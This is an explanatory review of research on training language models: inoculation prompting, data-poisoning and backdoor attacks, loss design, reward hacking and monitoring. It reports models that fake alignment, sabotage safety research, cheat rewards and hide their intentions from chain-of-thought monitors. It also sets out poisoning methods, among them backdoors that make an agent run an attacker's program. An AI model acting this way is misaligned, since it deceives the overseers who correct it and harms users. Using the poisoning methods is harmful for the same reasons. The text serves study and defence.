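If the educational framing weakened the effect, a designer might add such a framing on purpose. Tan and colleagues tried this with a method they called inoculation prompting. They put a short instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour in front of each training example, then left the instruction out when they tested the model. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. With "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

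The same approach also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code, a dataset of answers that cheat at their tasks, and the unusual tastes. In all three cases, the broad misalignment fell sharply, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that the method stops traits from being passed on through unrelated data.

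The loss function may explain why. For the negative log-likelihood, the gradient with respect to the score a model gives the correct token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. If the model gave the token a 1% chance, the gradient has size 0.99. If an instruction has already raised that chance to 90%, the size is only 0.1. Training on a bad answer should therefore change the model much less when an instruction makes that answer expected. Tan and colleagues give essentially the same explanation. It fits their control test, in which an instruction worded much like a successful one, but without the mention of faulty code, did not work.

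Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had the same idea independently and adopted the name Tan's team suggested. They tested it on four kinds of flawed data: code written only to pass the visible test, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, flattering answers to maths questions and toxic replies from Reddit. In each case the right instruction reduced the unwanted habit and mostly kept the useful skill. For the code, they trained a small model only on cheating solutions. With two of the four instructions, it wrote more correct programs than before training.

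Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The pattern did not hold in the fifth case because the starting model did not follow instructions.

Inoculation is fragile, though. In the flattery test, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution were right, and changing its first word from "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined more willing to misbehave on request.

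It may also hide the behaviour instead of preventing it, much as $v$ stored the wrong label in the toy example. Tan and colleagues found that a later instruction about writing code could still trigger broad misalignment in their inoculated models. This surprised them, and their account of the mechanism does not fully explain it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more broadly that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts, which means a test that uses only neutral questions would miss it.

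### The test in reinforcement learning

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so an added instruction changes the answers as well as the context. The most common problem there is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program stop before its tests run.

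In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a test of this, which Jose and Stastny summarise. Models that learned to hack on coding tasks went on to pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers told models during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, the models still hacked but did not develop the broader misbehaviour. This was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

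Attempts to repeat the result in 2026 have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so passing them required hacking. Models that learned to hack became broadly misaligned, but those trained with the added instruction scored about the same as models that had never hacked. However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. The difference has not been explained, though the fragility that Wichers and colleagues found is one possible cause.

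Jose and Stastny also asked whether a designer could inoculate a model in advance by adding documents instead of changing every training prompt. This would help when someone else does the later training. They generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults, and trained the model on them before the reinforcement learning. The method passed every ordinary check. The model spoke favourably of hacking, kept this view when challenged and approved of its own hacks.

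The model then learned to hack faster and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 for runs with the documents and between 0.25 and 0.36 for runs without them. Tice and colleagues had already failed to prevent emergent misalignment with their good examples, and Jose and Stastny cite another 2026 study, by Khursheed and colleagues, in which synthetic documents gave no benefit beyond ordinary fine-tuning on the same problem.

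Jose and Stastny think the documents fail when they have to overturn a link the model has already learned, here between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to create a new link, between hacking and a particular ethical stance, the models that later learned to hack adopted that stance. The evidence for this explanation comes from one model and two sets of documents. The model's answers before reinforcement learning looked equally good in both cases, so designers couldn't have used them to tell which documents would work. This also weakens the case for the 9% figure in *Alignment Pretraining*, since it too comes from asking a model what it would do.

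## How much can an attacker do through the training data?

An attacker who plants examples in someone else's dataset usually can't see the rest of the data or control the training run. The attacker picks the examples first, and the victim then trains on the combined data. Researchers write this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other.

Let $D_c$ be the clean examples and $D_p$ the examples the attacker adds, up to some limit. The attacker wants to find

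$$\max_{D_p}\; A(\hat\theta), \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} L(x, y, \theta)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training on all the data, which produces the parameters $\hat\theta$. The attacker solves the outer problem, where $A$ measures the harm. If the attacker wants to ruin a spam filter, $A$ could be the filter's loss on correctly labelled mail. If the attacker wants to plant a backdoor, $A$ is high when the model does what the attacker chose on inputs with the trigger and behaves normally on all other inputs. In another version, the attacker adds no data and only chooses the order of the clean examples.

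### A poisoned example

In the earlier worked example, the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) gave $w = 2$. Suppose the attacker may add one pair $(x, y)$, with $x$ between −3 and 3 and $y$ between −6 and 6, and wants the highest possible loss on the three clean pairs. The inner problem has an exact solution:

$$w = \frac{28 + xy}{14 + x^2}$$

The attacker has to push $w$ as far from 2 as possible. The best choices are (3, −6) and (−3, 6), which both give $w = (28 - 18)/(14 + 9) = 10/23$, or about 0.43. For an input of 3, the model then outputs 1.3 instead of the correct 6, and its average loss on the clean pairs rises from 0 to 11.4. Pushing $w$ upwards is much less effective, because no pair within the limits gets it above 2.28.

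The limits matter because an attacker who could choose any value of $y$ could set $w$ to any number with a single pair. For example, (3, −28/3) sets it to zero.

### Why the exact solution is out of reach for large networks

The example is easy because there is a formula for $w$. Without one, the direct approach is to train the model on a candidate set of poisoned examples, measure the harm, and repeat with another set, which takes a full training run for each candidate.

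Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov found a shortcut in 2012 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose training has a single best solution. At that solution, they could calculate how the parameters would move if a poisoned point moved slightly, and so move the point step by step towards greater harm. In their tests on handwritten digits, one such point raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. For a model with smooth loss, the calculation for a poisoned input $x_p$ with label $y_p$ is

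$$\nabla_{x_p} A = -\left(\nabla_{x_p} \nabla_\theta L(x_p, y_p, \hat\theta)\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta A(\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla_\theta A$, shows which changes to the parameters would do most harm. The bracket shows how moving the point changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, measures how strongly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. In the worked example, the same calculation for the label shows that lowering $y$ by 1 lowers $w$ by 3/23, or about 0.13.

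$H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 13 billion parameters it would have about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. In 2017 Luis Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues avoided storing or inverting $H$ with a method called back-gradient optimisation. It follows the victim's training steps in reverse to work out how the poisoned points affected the final parameters, and it can use a shortened training run. This made attacks on neural networks feasible. They also found that points built against one learning algorithm could harm another, so an attacker can build them using a substitute for the victim's model.

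Large language models add further obstacles. Their training doesn't reach the minimum that the formula assumes, and the result depends on random choices that the attacker can't see. Text consists of separate tokens, so the attacker can't shift an example by a small amount as one can with a picture. Most experiments on these models therefore skip the outer problem. Researchers write poisoned documents by a simple recipe, train on them and measure the effect. The counts below are what particular recipes needed, and a better recipe might need fewer.

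### Kinds of poisoning

Attackers can poison training data to lower a model's overall accuracy, change its output on chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor. Only some of these attacks require wrong labels.

| Aim | Effect on the finished model | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | More errors on ordinary inputs | The usual method, but not strictly necessary |
| Change the answer to chosen inputs | Errors on one or a few inputs, with little change elsewhere | Not necessary |
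| Plant a backdoor | Chosen behaviour on any input with the trigger | Usual for classifiers, but not necessary |

To lower a model's accuracy, attackers usually give training examples the wrong labels, which is called label flipping. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this degrades performance overall, while backdoors leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. A developer's ordinary tests can therefore catch the damage from label flipping but miss a backdoor.

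Correctly labelled training pairs can do harm when the model can't fit all the data, though not in the worked example, where any pair that follows the rule $y = 2x$ leaves $w$ at 2. With the rule "double it and add one", the best $w$ for inputs 1, 2 and 3 was 2.43. Adding the correct pair (−3, −5) moves it to 2.13, which makes the model's answers for the original three inputs worse on average.

In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues made a network misclassify a chosen picture by training it on correctly labelled pictures. They slightly altered a picture from another class so that a person would still see its correct class, but the network represented it much like the target picture. Training on the altered picture led the network to put the target in that class. Other researchers have also built backdoors from correctly labelled pictures. The distinction between right and wrong labels barely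 applies in pretraining, because whoever writes the text also writes the labels.

### Does the share or the count matter?

In attacks on overall accuracy, poisoned data have less effect when there are more clean data. If the victim has a hundred copies of each of the three clean pairs, the attacker's pair (3, −6) moves $w$ only to 1.97.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how fast such damage grows. They prove that if the loss is smooth and the clean data have a well-defined best solution $\theta_0$, a small poisoned share $\varepsilon$ moves the solution by

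$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g$$

where $H$ is now the second-derivative matrix for the clean data alone and $g$ is the difference between the poison's gradient and the clean gradient at $\theta_0$. The loss on clean data then normally grows with the square of $\varepsilon$. The worked example behaves this way. Giving the poisoned pair 1% of the weight in the average raises the clean loss by 0.027, and giving it 2% raises the loss by 0.107, about four times as much.

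Their own language models did not follow this rule. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, where higher values mean worse predictions. The increase in perplexity followed a non-integer power of $\varepsilon$, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare examples carry much of the useful signal in language, and that a finite training run learns only partly from them. In a simplified regression model, these conditions produce exponents below two, which makes small amounts of poison more harmful than the square rule predicts. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

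Backdoors can be harder to dilute with clean data. Suppose the model in the example has its second input, $c$, as in the earlier discussion of context, and $c$ is 1 only on the attacker's pair, so that it acts as the trigger. Training on $f(x, c) = wx + vc$ then gives $w = 2$ and $v = -12$. However many clean pairs the victim adds, $v$ stays at −12, because pairs with $c = 0$ contribute nothing to its gradient. The number of poisoned examples also affects how quickly the model learns the backdoor. In a single pass through the data with SGD and a fixed batch size, each poisoned example changes $v$ once, by an amount that doesn't depend on how much clean data surrounds it. A real network shares its parameters among all its tasks, so clean data can also change the parameters the backdoor uses, but the example gives a reason to expect the number of poisoned examples to matter more than their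 share of the data.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

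The attack aimed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. Gibberish was chosen partly because it could be measured during pretraining, by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 counted as a clear success.

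The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, every model size ended training with an increase above 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
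| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of 43 from the top of the table to the bottom, while the number of documents needed stays roughly the same. Earlier work usually assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

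Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia from saved weights, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. It needed more of them when each batch contained many, possibly because fewer separate training steps then include poisoned data. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data alone.

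The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the language-switching task on that model, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In one set of runs, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

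The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs in fine-tuning is near-constant. In the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Some defences guarantee a model's answers against a fixed number of poisoned examples, so for them the number of poisoned examples is more useful to know than their share of the dataset.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

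Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where poisoned examples had no effect until they added clean ones. In one experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists to the training data, written without the German instruction for prompts with other names or none. The model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German on 72% of test prompts with the chosen name and on none without it.

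Longer training on the poison alone did not produce the effect, and twenty times as much poison gave at most 4% German answers. The same thing happened in a small image classifier trained on mislabelled digits that carried a white patch. It misread six times as many patched test digits when its training data also included correctly labelled digits without the patch.

They explain this with regression. Suppose the victim trains only on the attacker's pair, with $x = 3$, $c = 1$ and $y = -6$. Any $w$ and $v$ with $3w + v = -6$ fit it exactly. A tiny penalty on large weights selects $w = -1.8$ and $v = -0.6$, so the ordinary input accounts for most of the bad answer. If the victim then adds the clean pairs, $w$ has to be 2, so $v$ has to be $-12$. On an unrelated input, represented by $x = 0$, the trigger now changes the answer by 12 instead of 0.6. The clean pairs fix the weight on the ordinary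 input, so the trigger's weight has to account for the bad answer.

Clarke and colleagues found limits to the effect. It still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and a second model learned to answer in German from the poisoned examples alone when there were enough of them. But the result is a problem for anyone who tests data sources one at a time. It also matters for inoculation prompting. When the researchers mixed inoculated examples with clean ones under a normal prompt, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 16% under the inoculation instruction but didn't change under the normal prompt.

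### The dispute over harmful behaviour

It is unclear how far the 250-document result applies to behaviour worse than gibberish. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes" and says it does not know whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that the main obstacle for attackers was already getting their pages into a training set. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

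*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the success of a harmful backdoor in a model that uses software tools depended on the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples, not their share. However, no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. The more general lesson of the 250-document study may therefore be that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour but doesn't grow much with the dataset.

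The second disagreement is about whether backdoors survive safety training. Souly and colleagues did not test this with realistic safety training, but they ran a small simulation. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for training a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 100 such examples cut it sharply without removing it. The test favours the defender because the training data opposed the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which real developers wouldn't know.

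Earlier results are mixed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining data was enough for a backdoor that made models output gibberish to survive later training, although the models got only 5% of a full pretraining run. Souly and colleagues note that in the same study, backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive.

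*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a harmful backdoor can last. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, training on ranked answers and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's program on the user's machine. They counted a test prompt as a success if the agent ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts.

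| Model size | Trigger of ordinary text | Trigger of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results are for their more effective type of poison. With the other type, the largest model reached only 3.2% on the ordinary trigger. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor. The rates look high because they count 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% for a single attempt. But Hu and colleagues argue that a released agent meets a trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success.

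Hu and colleagues used about half a million poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate, so this experiment does not show that 250 are enough. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents in the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate with the rare trigger fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The exact figure is unreliable because they did only one run at that level, and a run with more poison scored lower, at 0.8%. They did not test the ordinary trigger at low rates. Their 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that made much larger models produce gibberish. Planting a specific harmful action that survives later training seems to need much more poison than producing nonsense during pretraining.

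Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study to show that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and training on ranked answers, but that study's simulation found the opposite. Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for the claim, at least when the poison makes up a larger share of the training data. The effect was also stronger in larger models, but all three models trained on the same amount of data, and developers usually train larger models on more.

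An attacker must also get the documents into the training set. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a much broader route through public discussion pages, where anyone can add text to someone else's website. They stress the need to estimate how much of this added text remains after developers crawl and clean the data.

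### Poisoning several rounds

A developer's fine-tuning data and preference data may come from different suppliers, and most poisoning studies test one round of training at a time. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested attacks that span several rounds. They used models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

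Poisoning only the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked at first, but later training on clean human preferences brought its success rate close to zero. Poisoning only the reward model's preference data had little effect, even with 5% of the pairs altered. Poisoning both datasets produced a working backdoor. With direct training on ranked answers, which uses no reward model, the effects of the two attacks added up, and a fixed amount of poisoned data had more effect when split between the two training rounds than when concentrated in either.

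Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training switches a backdoor off without removing it. If so, the backdoor in the Pythia simulation may have remained despite the near-zero rates, although it came from pretraining and the one they studied came from fine-tuning. The attack assumes access to two datasets, which is more than a web publisher has but may be realistic for a contractor who supplies both.

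### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

An attacker can also use poisoned data to make a model reveal private information. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wanted a secret, such as an identity number, from someone else's training record, and knew only the record's format. The poisoned data made the model memorise the secret, and the attacker then recovered it by querying the trained model.

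Attackers who could both add training examples and change the loss function extracted up to 100% of the secrets from language models. Those who could only add training examples extracted up to 86%, and the model kept its general quality. The data-only attack also needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's. Still, it requires much less access than the malicious model code that Li and colleagues used to steal secrets, because the victim doesn't have to run any code the attacker wrote.

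Al Mamun and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a form of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. It stopped the model from writing out the secret. But at privacy settings that left the model useful, an attacker who could query the model's loss on chosen text still recovered the secret. Stronger settings blocked this too, but significantly reduced the model's performance.

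## What can be changed through the loss function?

One poisoned pair, (3, −6), moved the best $w$ in the worked example from 2 to 0.43, but only because the victim trained on squared error. With absolute error, the best $w$ for the same four pairs is still 2. When a model can't fit every example, the loss determines which mistakes count most, so designers can choose it with that in mind. An attacker who can edit the code that calculates the loss can change it too, for example to teach the model a second task without its owner's knowledge.

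### Penalties on weights

On the three clean pairs, the summed squared error is $14(w-2)^2$. Suppose the designer adds the penalty $14w^2$, so that training minimises

$$14(w-2)^2 + 14w^2$$

The first term pulls $w$ towards 2 and the second pulls it equally hard towards 0, so the loss is lowest at $w = 1$. The model then outputs 1, 2 and 3 where the correct answers are 2, 4 and 6, even though the data are correct.

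For a penalty of $kw^2$, the best value is $w = 28/(14+k)$, which shrinks as $k$ grows but never reaches zero. A penalty on the absolute size of the weight, $k|w|$, gives $w = 2 - k/28$, which reaches zero at $k = 56$. Statisticians call the first method ridge regression and the second the lasso. They use the lasso when they suspect most inputs are irrelevant, because it removes inputs from the model.

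A penalty has less effect on a parameter when more examples support its value. With a hundred copies of each clean pair, the penalty $14w^2$ lowers $w$ only to 1.98. The parameter behind a backdoor often has few examples supporting it, so a penalty can shrink it much more. Suppose the model with the trigger input, $f(x, c) = wx + vc$, is trained on a hundred copies of each clean pair and one poisoned pair. Without a penalty, $v$ is −12. Adding $w^2 + v^2$ to the summed loss cuts $v$ to about −6, which halves the effect of the trigger, and leaves $w$ at 1.99, so outputs on ordinary inputs barely change. But the same penalty would also halve the effect of a correct exception that appeared only once in the data, and a large network has no separate $v$ for each trigger.

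### Squared and absolute error

Each example pulls $w$ towards the value that fits it. Under squared error, the pull is $2|x|$ times the size of the error, so it grows as the fit gets worse. At $w = 2$ the clean pairs fit perfectly and don't pull, while the pair (3, −6) is off by 12 and pulls $w$ down with a strength of 72. As $w$ falls, the clean pairs start to pull it back up, and the two sides balance at about $w = 0.43$, where each side pulls with a strength of about 44.

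Under absolute error, each pair pulls on $w$ with a strength of $|x|$, however large its error. For any $w$ between −2 and 2, the clean pairs pull upwards with a strength of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and the poisoned pair pulls downwards with a strength of 3, so $w$ stays at 2. Making the label more extreme doesn't help the attacker. With (3, −600), the best $w$ is −77 under squared error and still 2 under absolute error.

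Absolute error limits the damage from a wrong label, but not from an extreme input or a large group of bad examples. Two copies of (3, −6) pull as hard as the three clean pairs together, so every $w$ between −2 and 2 has the same loss. A third copy moves the best value to −2. An attacker who can choose larger inputs needs only one pair, such as (7, −14), which pulls with a strength of 7 against the clean pairs' combined 6.

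A common compromise is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It is quadratic for errors below a chosen size and linear for larger ones. If the switch comes at an error of 1, the four pairs give $w = 1.79$.

Designers sometimes want outliers to influence a model. If a model must predict the same number for every case, minimising squared error gives the mean and minimising absolute error gives the median. Suppose nine of an insurer's ten customers claim nothing and the tenth claims £1,000. The model would predict £100 per customer with squared error and zero with absolute error. An insurer that based its premiums on the second prediction would collect nothing to cover the £1,000 claim, so the outlier is the most important example in its data.

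Robust losses also don't prevent a backdoor in the worked example. If the model has the trigger input, $w = 2$ and $v = -12$ fit all four pairs exactly, so the loss is zero under either kind of error and no clean pair conflicts with the poisoned one. The negative log-likelihood that language models train on already has some of the robustness of absolute error, because each token's gradient, $p - 1$, never exceeds 1 in size. But 250 documents were still enough to plant a backdoor, probably because the clean data didn't conflict with them.

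### Objectives for pretraining

Developers can also use the loss to build preferences into a model. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several objectives on the same pretraining text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the objectives differed in how they used the ratings. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

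| Objective | What happens to low-scoring text | Result compared with ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Training skips whole documents that score below a threshold | Best or second-best scores, but the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Stays in, with a marker before each segment that labels it good or bad | The only method among the best trade-offs on all three tasks |
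| Unlikelihood | Training lowers the probability of each of its tokens | Much less offensive text, but little change on the other two tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Counts for less, by a factor that depends on its score | Slightly better scores, with a significant loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but the factor compares the score with a predicted score | Similar to reward-weighted regression |

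Only the last three methods need a new formula. Filtering is the same as deleting documents. Conditional training keeps the ordinary negative log-likelihood and changes the context. Users of the finished model put the "good" marker in front of its output, so that the model draws on what it learned from good text. By contrast, inoculation prompting adds text only during training.

Unlikelihood minimises $-\log(1-p)$ for each token of a bad segment, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient with respect to the token's score is $p$, compared with $p - 1$ in ordinary training, so the method pushes hardest against bad tokens that the model already gives a high probability. However, it doesn't train the model on what to write instead. This may partly explain why unlikelihood did badly on some tests of ability, although Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

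Conditional training had the strongest results. It cut the average offensiveness score of the model's text by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It slightly beat ordinary pretraining on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It did less well at writing working programs. On one of the two measures of that skill, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining.

They also compared these models with ones that pretrained normally and used the scores only later. On personal information, the model with conditional training throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), one that switched to it halfway scored 0.0018, and one that switched for roughly the last tenth scored 0.0023. A second language model also wrote prompts designed to extract personal information. After ten rounds of these attempts, the model with conditional training throughout scored as badly as a fine-tuned one did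 after one round. No objective made the models safe against such prompts, and the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

The ranking is less certain because the models were tiny even for 2023 and the comparison did not completely isolate the objectives. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's later restatement of the work, notes that filtering scored whole documents while conditional training scored smaller pieces. Filtering could therefore discard all the useful text in a document because of one offensive sentence, while conditional training would not, which may explain some of filtering's disadvantage.

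Parts of the approach appeared in larger systems. Korbak and colleagues report that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 added such markers to only a fraction of its pretraining text and got good results on offensive language. But much of the later work put preferences into the loss after pretraining. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a loss for pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_a$) and one rejected ($y_b$):

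$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{P_0(y_a \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_b \mid x)}{P_0(y_b \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$P_0$ is the model before this round of training, $\beta$ is a hyperparameter, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Mistral's training on ranked answers for Ministral 3 uses a method from the same family.

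This loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 3. The loss falls to 0.31, and the probability lost by both answers moves to others that nobody compared.

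### Reward as the objective

All these losses score a model on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training tries to raise their average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

Some rewards are easy to calculate, such as whether a program passes its tests. Others depend on human judgement, and because asking a person about every answer would take too long, a reward model is used instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a reward model and also penalised the model being trained for moving away from the original language model. The penalty on large weights pulls the weights towards zero, and this one similarly pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour.

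The penalty is needed because a measurable reward is only a stand-in for the real goal. The two may agree on nearly all the answers a model gives at first, but training favors the highest-scoring answers, including any that the reward rates too highly. A reward model learns from answers that people compared, and as with any learner, those examples do not determine its scores for very different answers.

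The size of the effect depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. Suppose a model gives a sound answer 99% of the time and receives a reward of 1 for it. The other 1% of the time, it gives an answer that only looks good, which the reward model mistakenly scores as 2. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

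| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Share of answers that merely look good |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With no penalty, the best policy gives only the bad answer. The reward model is equally wrong in every row, but a weaker penalty lets training follow it further. Average reward also rises down the table, so a developer who watches only the reward will think training is going well.

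The same problem affects the evidence on pretraining objectives. Korbak and colleagues scored the models' output, including in tests with adversarial prompts, with the same automatic scorers that had rated the training text. A model that learned to write offensive text the scorers missed would have looked like a success. The risk is smaller than in reinforcement learning, because the models didn't learn from scores of their own output, but an independent measure would have been better evidence.

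Reward hacking remains common in some current models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives results from the testing company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. The figures come from one company's tests, and we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to the design of the reward and how much to the data or later safeguards.

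Researchers are only starting to measure which pressures in training make a habit more common. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposes a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo argues that discussion of the subject is currently mostly qualitative. A quantitative account would help designers change the part of the reward that causes a problem, instead of penalising the resulting behaviour.

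### Monitoring inside the reward

Designers can try to reduce reward hacking by adding a monitor, often another language model, that reads each attempt and lowers the reward when it finds cheating. The reward is still an imperfect measure of what the designers want, because training now favours both honest work and cheating that the monitor misses.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor that detects cheating well early in training may miss it later. The risk is greater when the monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning in which models often state what they intend to do. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they included a monitor's assessment of that reasoning in the reward, the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

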